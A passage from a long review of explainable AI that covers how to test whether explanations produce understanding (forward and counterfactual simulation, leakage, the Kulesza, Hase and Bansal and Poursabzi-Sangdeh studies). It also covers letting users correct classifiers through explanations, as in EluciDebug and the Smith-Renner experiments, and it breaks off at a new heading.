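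In Buchholz's terms, the ruling fixes the topic (how the system used this person's data), the stakeholder (the person herself) and the goal (contesting the decision). It doesn't prescribe an instrument, but it rules some out. A full list of weights, which would be ideal for Carol, isn't enough on its own because most people couldn't use it. A surrogate that reproduces the refusal for the wrong reasons should fail too, because it doesn't describe the procedure the system actually applied. A counterfactual may satisfy the ruling, consistent with Buchholz's view that counterfactuals suit people who want to contest a decision.

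The ruling also treats officials and customers as separate audiences for an explanation. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the protected information to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. The official may need the formula to check a claim that the customer receives in two sentences. This partly addresses the Vienna court's worry that a company could otherwise supply false information without anyone noticing. But the judgment doesn't specify how the customer could check an explanation herself, and she can't tell whether a counterfactual is true just by reading it. Even a true counterfactual only helps her contest her own refusal and doesn't let her correct the model.

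### From aims to requirements and tests

A person's job title is not enough to choose a method, because one job can involve several aims. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* recommends surrogates for developers and validators (such as auditors), and counterfactuals for operators, validators and people affected by decisions. But it lists both analysing and improving a model among developers' goals, and a surrogate on its own only lets Carol analyse the model.

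For correction, Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to specify what a person can modify, who may modify it, and how the change reaches the model. Few methods come with this information, so whoever chooses one has to supply it. The table below applies the same approach to the other aims. For each aim, it lists what a particular person wants to do, the properties the explanation therefore needs, and a test of whether it works.

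| Aim | Stakeholder | Properties required | Test to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand what the model does | User, such as Alice | Faithful for the cases she will meet; short enough to use; clear about where it stops applying | Ask her to predict the model's output for new and altered inputs, with and without the explanation |
| Remove a fault | Developer with access to the model, such as Carol | Faithful; points to something she can change, such as a weight or training example | Let her make the change, then check on new cases that the fault has gone and nothing else has broken |
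| Remove a fault | User without technical training | As above, but in familiar terms, with controls in the explanation and a way to undo changes | The same test with real users, recording how much effort they needed |
| Decide whether to deploy or repair | Developer or manager | Separates sound models from faulty ones well enough to change the decision | Use models with known faults and compare the utility of decisions made with and without the explanation |
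| Decide whether to follow a prediction | Operator, such as a doctor | Adds something to the operator's own judgement | Give the explanation to a random half of operators and compare the quality of their decisions |
| Contest a decision | Person affected | Describes the procedure actually applied to her data; concise; in plain language | Plant errors in some decisions and see whether people can find them and argue against them |
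| Get a different decision next time | Person affected | Recommends changes that she can make, and allows for their side effects | Follow people who make the changes and see whether the decision changes |
| Check compliance with a rule | Auditor or regulator | Covers all the behaviour that the rule governs; hard for the model's owner to manipulate | Plant violations in some models and count how many the auditors find |

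## Testing whether an explanation produces understanding

Suppose Alice reads an explanation of how her mail program sorts messages, finds it clear and feels that she understands the sorting. Her feeling is weak evidence that she does. Researchers can also question her about how the program works, ask her to predict where it will put new messages, or alter a message and ask whether its folder would change. Her predictions are the most direct evidence, because someone who understands a program should be able to say what it will do.

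### Evaluation with and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations into three levels:

- Application-grounded: people do the real task. Alice might use the program on her own mail for a month.
- Human-grounded: people do a simplified task, such as predicting the folder for twenty sample messages.
- Functionally grounded: nobody takes part, and a formal measure stands in for the quality of the explanation. The number of words in it would be one such measure.

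They think functionally grounded evaluation works best for types of model that researchers have already tested on people. Without such tests, nobody knows whether the measure it uses reflects understanding. Vilone and Longo give model size as an example of a measure that failed. Researchers often assume that smaller models are easier to understand, but participants in one study found some larger models more comprehensible because those models contained more relevant information.

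Vilone and Longo divide evaluations into human-centred ones, which involve people, and objective ones, which use formal metrics and automated procedures. The human-centred category includes both the application-grounded and human-grounded levels of Doshi-Velez and Kim. Vilone and Longo divide it further into qualitative studies with open questions and quantitative studies with closed ones. Zhang and colleagues found that other reviews split human-centred from objective evaluations in much the same way, under different names.

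The labels are misleading because a prediction test involves people and also has right answers. For example, Vilone and Longo themselves classify a field trial in a company's sales department as objective, and researchers' inspections of their own heatmaps as human-centred. These inspections provide little evidence about whether anyone else would understand the heatmaps. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls for more tests that are both objective and human-centred, because most existing studies with people collect only opinions, such as how satisfied participants are.

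### Asking people whether they understand

It is easy to ask people how well they understand an AI system's decisions, but their ratings don't show whether they could predict its next one. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people saw visual explanations of a system's decisions, with or without accompanying text by a language model. The text raised their ratings of how well they understood the decisions and how much they trusted the system. The increase in trust seemed to come partly from the feeling of understanding. Fluent text that was wrong might have raised these ratings just as much.

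Psychologists have known for decades that people overestimate their understanding. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes Rozenblit and Keil's work on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they know how a zip or a bicycle works but lose confidence when they have to explain it in detail. It also describes a study by Chromik and colleagues that found the same illusion with explainable AI. After reading explanations, users felt that they understood a model but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

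The illusion can survive contrary evidence. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* describes "knowledge shields", arguments that learners use to protect an oversimplified belief. If Alice believes that her program sorts messages by topic and then sees that her hockey folder contains Bob's message about the pitcher, she may decide that the message must include a hockey term she overlooked.

Ratings and comprehension questions about an interface can still show where it confuses people. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people deciding on loans understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones. This finding is useful to designers, but it doesn't show how well people understood the model being explained.

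### Scoring a mental model

A researcher can ask users how a program works and mark their answers, instead of asking whether they understand it. Kulesza and colleagues did this in their 2013 study of 17 people and a song recommender. The recommender chose artists by finding listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs by combining the votes of 100 decision trees.

The printed explanations varied in soundness and completeness. The soundest sheets described the actual set of trees, the medium ones described a single tree that imitated it, and the least sound described a tree with only one feature. The most complete sheets showed all 15 similar listeners and an overview of the whole process, while the least complete showed five listeners and no overview.

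| Soundness | Completeness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| High | Low | Some of the worst scores |
| Low | High | Second-best average score, but the three lowest ratings for trust |

Each person's score was the number of correct statements about the recommender minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. The highest score was 8.4. People with highly complete sheets named an average of 5.5 features that the recommender used, compared with 4.3 for everyone else. They also wrongly named fewer features that it didn't use, an average of 4.6 compared with 6.3. Everyone assumed at some point that the recommender had information it lacked, such as the tone of the singer's voice, although each person's sheet listed all the information it had.

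Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness, but each group had only four or five people, so their conclusion is more a reasonable hypothesis than a finding.

However, the scoring method rightly measured understanding of the recommender rather than of the sheets. The medium sheets more or less showed the recommender following a single path through a decision tree, but the scoring counted that claim as an error. Someone who read the sheets carefully and repeated them could therefore lose points.

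Marking open answers takes judgement, and articulate people may score better than others who understand just as much. Closed questions partly avoid these problems. Vilone and Longo describe a study of a credit model in which participants answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model accepted everyone over 60, and predicted its decision on a new application. The researchers recorded their accuracy, confidence and speed.

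### Predicting the model's output

In forward simulation, a person predicts a model's output for a new input. The prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even if that output is wrong. Lipton's definition of simulatability required a person to work through the model's calculations, but researchers who run these tests usually call a model simulatable if people can predict its output by any means.

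Some people would predict well without an explanation, so researchers compare accuracy with and without one:

simulation gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Suppose Alice predicts the folder for 20 new messages and gets 12 right. She then studies explanations of some older messages, tries again and gets 15 right. Her accuracy rises from 60% to 75%.

Suppose the researcher instead shows Alice an explanation of each message she has to predict. For Bob's message about the pitcher, the explanation lists +3 for "bob", −1.5 for "pitcher" and a total of 1.5. Alice only has to notice that totals above zero go to hockey. She gets all 20 right, a gain of 40 points, because the explanations leak the answers. When the explanations disappear, she may do no better than before. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) mentions an extreme case in which the explanation is a full stop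 for one category and a comma for the other.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) offers a statistical correction. It separates explanations that give the answer away on their own from those that don't, works out the average gain in each group, and takes the plain average of the two:

adjusted gain = ½ × (gain with leaking explanations + gain with non-leaking explanations)

If 90 of 100 explanations leak and produce a gain of 40 points, and the other 10 produce no gain, the ordinary average is 36 points and the adjusted gain is 20, which is still far too high for explanations that taught nobody anything. *Evaluating Explanations* makes a similar objection and recommends withholding explanations during the test. This seems the better solution, particularly because good explanations often have to reveal the answer. In two collections of explanations written by people, about 85% and 97%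 leaked it.

Alice could also score well by ignoring the program and sorting the messages by topic herself. If she sorts all 20 correctly and the program gets 18 right, her answers will match the program's on those 18 even if she doesn't know how it works. Researchers can prevent this by choosing test cases so that the program is wrong on half of them, in which case she would score only 50% by sorting the messages herself.

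### Predicting the effect of a change

In counterfactual simulation, people see an input and the model's output, and then have to work out how a change to the input would affect the output. Doshi-Velez and Kim's version asks what change would produce a desired output. Later studies mostly supply the change and ask for the new output, which is easier to mark. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two stages of such a test as

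ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)
ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

where P is the person or program making the prediction, x is the original input, y is the model's output for it, x′ is the altered input, and e is an explanation of y. The only difference between the stages is e.

This test comes closest to Weld and Bansal's definition of intelligibility, the ability to predict how changing a feature will change the output. But here too, the explanation can give away the answer. If Alice has just read that Bob's message would have gone to baseball if somebody else had sent it, asking her what would have happened if Carol had sent it only tests her memory. It is better to ask whether Bob's message would still go to hockey if it also mentioned an inning, which it would, with a total of 0.5.

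Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used both kinds of simulation and guarded against leaks and guessing. Their 32 participants, students with some training in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 answers. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

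In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the output for the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output for altered inputs before and after seeing explanations for the original inputs.

Besides LIME and Anchors, the experiment tested a prototype method, which classifies a case by its most similar known example, and a decision-boundary method, which shows a series of small edits that eventually change the prediction. It also tested a composite of all four methods. The table gives the gains in percentage points, first by type of data and then by type of test.

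| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME's gain on income records and the prototype method's gain in counterfactual simulation were statistically significant. LIME's true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points. Either result could also be due to chance, since among 20 comparisons about one would look significant even if no method worked. The other methods may have helped by amounts too small for the experiment to detect.

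Students in Hase and Bansal's test saw the same material twice, so practice may account for some or all of any gain that Hase and Bansal attribute to the explanations. Comparing these students with a control group that saw the material twice without explanations, or with useless ones, could settle this. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) describes a large experiment that included a "placebo explanation" for comparison. In that experiment, feature attributions improved people's decisions only marginally and sometimes made them worse.

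One of Hase and Bansal's examples shows how an accurate explanation can fail. The network rated a sentence about "a bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchors gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for this. Students then had to predict the rating after several words were changed, with "teary" replacing "bittersweet". The rule no longer applied, so it didn't help them predict the new rating. Similarly, "any message from Bob goes to hockey" is true of the toy classifier but doesn't help Alice predict where messages from anyone else will go.

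The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" The composite was among the best rated, though it produced no clear gain. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The experiment found no evidence that ratings were related to accuracy, though they may be.

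### Confidence and accuracy in recent studies

Many recent explanations come from language models, which can describe their own reasoning in fluent prose. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict how GPT-4, by then an old model, would answer altered versions of yes-or-no questions. With GPT-4's explanations, participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

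Hong and Roth describe the explanations as helpful. With them, participants gave about 15 more correct answers out of 700 overall, and the gain reached 6 points for some types of question, but confidence rose by more than a third. Some participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one because of a plausible detail in the explanation. One read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

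Many researchers now use language models as test subjects because experiments with people are slow and expensive. Hong and Roth's results suggest caution about this substitution. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, far more than for people. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60% of the time, while random guesses would agree about half the time.

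Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models often seem to bypass the explanations when asked to predict another model's classifications. They mostly solved the classification task themselves. In one test, a sensible description of the category "dentist", with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", led to the same average score as an unhelpful one about professors and scholarship.

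Researchers can hide the category names so that the language model needs the explanation, but an explanation that reveals those names then helps the model more. Poché and colleagues tried "explanations" that merely named the predicted category. These revealed which hidden label stood for which category, and they beat every real method of the same type. Researchers who ranked methods by this test alone would have chosen the one that gives no information about how the classifier works.

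The gain also depends on the reader. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), language models' ordinary explanations of their own behaviour didn't help any of five other models predict it. After training to explain themselves, the models gave more specific explanations. These helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the details were often wrong. A gain measured on one group of readers, human or artificial, may not hold for another.

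There is still no standard procedure for testing whether an explanation produces understanding. In *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly report on a 2025 seminar where researchers called for common metrics and reusable experimental designs. Until these exist, two studies meant to measure understanding may measure quite different things.

### Predicting a model but missing its mistakes

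Even a person who predicts a model's output well may not notice when the model is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some people saw how the model calculated the price, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others saw only the result. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same price in nearly every case.

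For each apartment in the first experiment, people guessed what price the model would give, saw its actual price, and then made their own estimate. If m is the model's price, g is a person's guess at it and u is their own estimate, the two main measures are

simulation error = |m − g|
deviation = |m − u|

Low simulation error means that the person can predict the model's output, while low deviation means that they follow it. Following the model is sensible when it is right and harmful when it is badly wrong.

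People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the results of the eight-feature model. The model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it did not account for how unusual that combination was. People who could see the model's workings stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

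Suppose the model prices an apartment at $1.5 million when it is worth $1 million. Someone who knows the model's formula predicts that price exactly, then estimates the apartment's value at $1.45 million. Someone who doesn't know the formula predicts that the model will price it at $1.2 million and gives the same figure as their own estimate. The first person has a simulation error of zero and understands the model better, but the second person's estimate is $250,000 closer to the apartment's actual value.

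This can happen because the two tasks need different knowledge. To predict the model, people have to apply its rule, including any mistakes in it. To notice a mistake, they have to compare the result with what they know about apartments. Alice could learn the mail program's rule perfectly, predict that Bob's message about the pitcher will go to hockey, and be satisfied when it does. She'll notice the mistake only if she also thinks about what the message says.

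Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why people did worse when they could see the model's workings. The extra numbers may have distracted people from the odd layout. People who had just predicted the model's inflated price may also have anchored on it when making their own estimate.

The results of the later experiments fit distraction better, though they don't rule out some anchoring. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they knew about the model, and the difference disappeared. The difference came back in the fourth, which left out the step of guessing the model's price, but it mostly disappeared when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

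The evidence has limits. The researchers invented the three-bathroom apartment, so it had no true price. For a real but less unusual apartment, participants in the different groups deviated from the model by similar amounts. Participants also could not change the model, so the experiments measured whether they were ready to overrule a prediction, which is only a first step towards correcting the model.

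Seeing the model's workings did help the researchers find the fault. They designed the odd apartments after noticing how much the formula added for a bathroom. Like Carol, they were searching the model for weaknesses, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another. The same display can therefore help a developer find a fault while making a user less likely to notice its effects.

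### How much detail people can take in

A faithful explanation of a complicated model may contain more than anyone can absorb. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first two experiments, people who saw the workings of the eight-feature model were the worst at predicting it, behind even those who saw no workings. But Kulesza and colleagues' participants did best with the most detailed sheets.

The difference may be due to time and attention. Kulesza's participants attended sessions of up to two hours, and a researcher asked them after every song why the program had chosen it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants were online workers whose job was to estimate prices. Most software users are probably more like the online workers, and the evidence from that study is also much stronger because it had hundreds of people in each group.

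Detail did not always help in Kulesza's study either. People with highly sound explanations expressed uncertainty or asked for more information roughly twice as often as the others. They also concentrated on the complicated sheet about individual songs and looked less at the overview of the whole process. Kulesza and colleagues suggest making an explanation less sound but keeping it complete if users don't think the full version is worth the effort. Participants with these less sound but complete explanations found them most worth the effort, but also trusted them least.

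This advice is risky when the goal is correction. Carol could waste a day looking for a rule that exists only in the simplified version. She would be better off with an incomplete list of true weights, if it includes the one for "bob". Alice might do well with a simplified account of the whole program, as long as it predicts the folders for the kinds of mail she receives.

Designers also don't have to show all the detail at once. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose hiding a model's workings until someone asks for them, having people make their own estimate first, and flagging unusual cases. To decide how much to show Alice by default, a designer could test lists of five, twenty and fifty words on different groups of users and see where the simulation gain stops rising. The designer should include some messages that the program misfiles and ask users separately which folder each one belongs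 in, because the list that makes the program easiest to predict may not be the one that helps people notice its mistakes.

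## Letting users correct a model through its explanation

The term "correctability" comes from explanatory debugging, an approach in which a program shows users how it made a prediction and they correct the program by changing that explanation. For example, if Alice's mail program files Bob's message about a baseball pitcher under hockey, she can tell the program why the message doesn't belong there.

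Kulesza and colleagues open their 2015 paper with a similar case. An engineer wants her email program to put a colleague's messages in a sports folder if they mention hockey, in a project folder if they concern their current project, and otherwise in a folder for that colleague. She could teach the program these distinctions by example, but the hockey season might end before she had enough messages to do so.

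### Early versions

The case for involving users is that a mail program adapts to one person's mail, so only that person can judge whether it has adapted well. *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naïve Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) describes a mail program that answered questions such as why a message would go to a particular folder. Users could change an answer they disliked, and the program immediately adjusted its predictions. The paper also reports that some people's corrections had made the predictions worse in the group's earlier tests.

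In the 2010 paper that proposed explanatory debugging, nine students first marked up paper transcripts, correcting the labels on each segment and explaining their reasoning. They often cited phrases or whole segments, while many text classifiers of the time used only single words. At first, almost all the students thought the computer relied on single keywords. After seeing explanations, most described more complicated reasoning, though some still expected a probable rule to hold every time.

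Kulesza and colleagues then built AutoCoder, a program that labels segments of a transcript, for example as "Seeking Information" or "Information Lost". Once the user had labelled three segments, AutoCoder predicted the rest and showed the reasons for its predictions, such as the absence of a question mark. Users could delete a reason or add one by highlighting words.

In a test, 74 people each used two of four versions. All four gave reasons and let people correct them. The second added details about the program's logic, such as how many segments each rule might affect. The third instead added information about the program's output, including a pie chart of its confidence in each prediction, and the fourth added both.

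Only the third version improved significantly on a program that learned from people's relabelling and ignored their reasons. The average gain was 18%, but individual results ranged from a 33% loss to a 204% gain. With the other versions, many corrections did more harm than good. People found the second version the most frustrating and demanding, even though they could correct it. Kulesza and colleagues couldn't tell whether information about output is more useful in general or they had just displayed it better.

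### Seven principles

The 2015 paper sets out three principles for explaining a model to users and four for letting them correct it:

- Be sound: don't describe the model as simpler than it is. Explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree breaks this principle.
- Be complete: include everything the model uses. Showing ten words from a model that uses 10,000 breaks this principle.
- Don't overwhelm: keep the explanation short and concrete enough for people to read.
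- Be actionable: let people make corrections in the explanation itself.
- Be reversible: let people undo their changes.
- Always honour feedback: make sure that corrections count. A study of learning thermostats found that people gave up on correcting a system that seemed to ignore them.
- Show incremental changes: after each correction, show what has changed, even if the change is small.

Kulesza and colleagues simplified the model itself so that a short explanation could be true and complete without overwhelming people. This works only if the simpler model is accurate enough.

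Acting on feedback is also difficult because people can contradict their earlier corrections, and a system may have to weigh a label on one message against an instruction about a word.

### The EluciDebug mail program

Kulesza and colleagues applied these principles in EluciDebug, the hockey and baseball mail program. It starts with only the ten words that best distinguish the two folders in the training messages. In the researchers' tests, increasing the number to 50 did not make the classifier more accurate.

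When the user selects a message, a panel explains the prediction in two parts. A word cloud shows the relevant words in the message, coloured by topic and sized by how strongly they indicate that topic. A bar chart shows how many messages each folder contains, because the classifier favours the fuller folder. Finally, the panel shows how the two parts combine into the program's confidence.

A second panel lists every word the classifier uses, each with one bar for hockey and one for baseball. Users can add or remove words, or drag a bar to change how much a word counts. While they type a new word, the program shows how many messages contain it, which helps them avoid words that are too rare to be useful. After each change, arrows mark the numbers that rose or fell, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted folder changed. An undo button can reverse any number of edits to the word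 list.

EluciDebug doesn't replace deleted words automatically. If Alice deleted "bob" from the list, the program would not switch to another clue to the sender, unlike the newsgroup classifier, which did so when the headers were removed.

The program doesn't fully satisfy its designers' principles. Users can't edit the word cloud that explains a particular message, so they have to find the word again in the other panel. This adds a little of the work that actionable explanations are meant to remove.

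### How an edit changes the classifier

EluciDebug uses naive Bayes, which estimates how likely a message is to belong to each folder by multiplying probabilities:

score for hockey = Pr(hockey) × Pr(w₁ | hockey) × Pr(w₂ | hockey) × …

Pr(hockey) is the share of training messages in the hockey folder, and Pr(w₁ | hockey) is the probability that a word picked at random from that folder's messages is w₁. The program calculates the same score for baseball and chooses the folder with the higher one. It estimates each word's probability in a folder as

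Pr(w | folder) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

where F is the number of times the word occurs in that folder's training messages and ΣF is the total for all the words. The term p adds some imaginary occurrences, normally one per word, and Σp is their total. Without them, a single word that had never appeared in the hockey folder would reduce the whole hockey score to zero.

When Alice drags a word's hockey bar upwards, she increases p for that word in the hockey folder. The program then acts as if the word had appeared in more hockey messages.

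Suppose the program knows 50 words, every p is 1, and each folder contains 100 counted words. One word appears twice in hockey messages and once in baseball messages. The last column below gives the probability that a message is about hockey, based on this word alone, if the folders contain equal numbers of messages.

| Situation | Pr(word given hockey) | Pr(word given baseball) | Probability of hockey |
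|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (1 + 2) / (50 + 100) = 0.0200 | (1 + 1) / (50 + 100) = 0.0133 | 0.60 |
| Alice raises the hockey p to 10 | (10 + 2) / (59 + 100) = 0.0755 | 0.0133 | 0.85 |
| Ten times as much data, same p | (10 + 20) / (59 + 1,000) = 0.0283 | (1 + 10) / (50 + 1,000) = 0.0105 | 0.73 |
| Ten times as much data, every p also multiplied by ten | (100 + 20) / (590 + 1,000) = 0.0755 | (10 + 10) / (500 + 1,000) = 0.0133 | 0.85 |

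The third row shows that if p were fixed, Alice's nine extra imaginary occurrences would have less effect as the real counts grew. Without her edit, the larger dataset would give a probability of 0.66, so the edit now adds only 7 percentage points, compared with 25 at first. EluciDebug prevents this by recalculating p as new messages arrive, which keeps both the ratio of p to F and the ratio of their totals constant.

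The drawback of this solution is that if Alice was wrong about the word, new data won't make her boost fade, so she has to notice the mistake and undo it herself. It also isn't clear how the rule applies to a word that has never appeared in the folder, since a ratio to an F of zero is undefined. Kulesza and colleagues don't discuss this case, though they recommend the approach for teaching a program about a topic before it has any examples.

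An edit also affects other words. Raising one p from 1 to 10 increases the hockey total from 150 to 159, which makes every other word slightly weaker evidence for hockey. A second word with the same counts as the first would fall from 0.60 to 0.59.

Naive Bayes makes this kind of correction easy because each word has its own number in each folder, which the user can see and change. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviews 15 studies that used explanations and human feedback to fix models that process language. Five used naive Bayes, and only two used pretrained language models.

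### Testing EluciDebug

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version without explanations or word editing, which they could correct only by moving messages into folders. The classifier began with five hockey and five baseball messages, and participants had 1,185 unlabelled messages to work with. They had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

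The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score. For the hockey folder, precision is the share of messages in the folder that belong there, and recall is the share of all hockey messages that the program put there. F1 combines them and ranges from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Average result | EluciDebug | Version without explanations or word editing |
|---|---|---|
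| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 61 | Not possible |
| Gain in F1 per action | 0.0034 | 0.0016 |
| Final F1, selected words only | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1, all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People using EluciDebug replaced most of the program's original vocabulary, removing an average of 7.4 of its ten starting words. Each of their actions improved the classifier about twice as much as the other group's did, and they produced better classifiers in the same half-hour. They also rated their program more helpful, 4.8 out of 6 compared with 4.3, and there was no evidence that they found the task harder.

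The ranking reversed when the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages. This analysis used people's labels but not their edits to words, so it mainly compared classifiers trained on about 47 labels from EluciDebug's users with classifiers trained on about 182 from the other group. EluciDebug's users might have labelled more messages if labelling had been their only task. Three of them labelled none, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56.

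The word lists edited by EluciDebug's users gave an average F1 of 0.85. Discarding all their edits and letting the classifier use every word gave 0.87. A short word list makes the program easier to explain and edit, but here half an hour of editing didn't quite recover the accuracy lost by using one.

The edits may still have been useful for correction. A classifier trained on every word could have used posters' names and addresses, which may account for some of its high score. Someone who removed a name might therefore have lowered F1 while fixing the kind of fault that bothers Carol. Kulesza and colleagues asked people to maximise accuracy, so their experiment doesn't show how well people can remove a particular fault.

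Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues that comes closer to Carol's aim. Online workers looked at LIME explanations of ten predictions by a newsgroup classifier and marked words that shouldn't matter. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. They did this for three rounds, and after each one the classifier did better on messages without the misleading clues. The workers never edited the model's weights, so this approach also works for models that don't have a single weight for each word.

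### Did understanding make people better at correcting?

To measure understanding, Kulesza and colleagues gave participants three short training messages about swimming and tennis. Participants then predicted how a classifier trained on those messages would sort twelve new ones, and gave their reasons. The researchers scored only the reasons, because participants could guess the topics.

Most of the difference between the groups came from four messages whose classification depended on a "subtle" word, one that appeared in the training messages but had no real connection with the topic, such as Bob's name in Alice's mail. EluciDebug's users scored 6.8 out of 8 on these messages, compared with 2.8 for the other group. However, EluciDebug's users had a list of important words like the one in EluciDebug during the test, so they may have read some of the answers off it. The result therefore doesn't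 show that they had learned more about how the classifier works, but it is still relevant to Alice because she would have the list in front of her in practice.

Both groups did badly on questions about the effect of folder size, averaging 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8. EluciDebug's panel explained this effect for every prediction, but most of its users answered none of those questions correctly.

Across all 77 people, the correlation between understanding and the F1 score of their classifiers was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it suggests that people's ranking on one measure accounts for only about 8% of the variation in their ranking on the other. Even this may exaggerate the link, because EluciDebug's users had higher averages on both measures, which could produce a correlation in the combined data even if understanding made no difference within either group.

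The experiment also couldn't separate the effect of explanations from that of word editing, because one group had both and the other had neither. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, separated the two effects in two experiments of 180 people each, again with hockey and baseball messages and a naive Bayes classifier. The first experiment used a weak classifier, trained on 16 messages and 76.5% accurate, and the second used a strong one, trained on 200 messages and 94.4% accurate.

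Participants imagined deciding whether to use the classifier to sort their boss's mail, and each reviewed 20 of its predictions. Half of them saw the three most influential words highlighted in each message. Within each half, a third gave the classifier no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected its predictions, and a third named three words that it should use. The researchers applied the feedback after the session, so the classifier didn't change during it.

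Naming words raised the weak classifier's accuracy to an average of 86.2%, and correcting its predictions raised it to 83.6%. Seeing an explanation changed the improvement by less than 0.2 percentage points. In this task, people could give useful corrections without knowing how the classifier worked, because they already knew which words suggest hockey. EluciDebug's advantage may also have come more from word editing than from its explanations.

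Smith-Renner and colleagues' design probably underestimates the value of explanations for removing faults. Participants could tell the classifier which words to use but couldn't tell it to stop using one, and the researchers had deleted the line naming the sender. If Alice had to list three useful words for Bob's message, she might suggest "pitcher" even without an explanation. But she would have no reason to tell the program to ignore Bob's name unless an explanation showed that the program was using it.

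### Does an explanation without correction frustrate people?

Kulesza and colleagues guessed that people would be frustrated if they could see what was wrong with a program but had no clear way to fix it. They couldn't test this in 2015 because everyone in their experiment who had explanations could also make corrections.

Smith-Renner and colleagues did include such a group. The table shows the percentage of each group, about 30 people, who agreed they would feel frustrated using the classifier.

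| Classifier | Explanation | No feedback | Feedback on predictions | Feedback on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | No | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Weak | Yes | 73% | 62% | 48% |
| Strong | No | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Strong | Yes | 23% | 27% | 10% |

Explanations made people more frustrated and feedback made them less so, but there was no significant sign that the effect of one depended on the other. With the weak classifier, the most frustrated group had explanations and no way to give feedback, which seems to support the guess that people were frustrated because they couldn't act on the explanations. But if that were the reason, explanations should have caused much less frustration among those who could give feedback. Instead, they raised the figure by 23 points without feedback, 35 points with feedback on predictions and 25 points with feedback on words.

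Participants' comments suggest they were frustrated simply because the explanations drew attention to how bad the classifier was. Many complained that it had highlighted the wrong words. The 2010 experiment fits this account, because people found the version with extra detail about the program's logic the most frustrating, even though they could correct it.

The highlighting method may also have contributed. It chose the words with the largest difference between their hockey and baseball probabilities, regardless of which probability was higher, so it could highlight "pitcher" in a message the classifier had labelled as hockey, as if the word had supported that prediction. Smith-Renner and colleagues note that this happened more with the weak classifier.

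The strong classifier's results look more like what Kulesza and colleagues expected. Explanations were associated with more frustration among people who couldn't give feedback and less among those who could suggest words. But none of these differences was statistically significant, and few people in any group were frustrated.

Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend providing explanations and feedback together. This is good advice for anyone who wants users to find faults, but the study's frustration ratings alone don't support it. Among people who used the weak classifier, those who could give feedback but saw no explanation were the least frustrated. A designer who cared only about frustration would remove the explanation, and Alice would never find out about Bob's name.

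### Does giving feedback lower trust?

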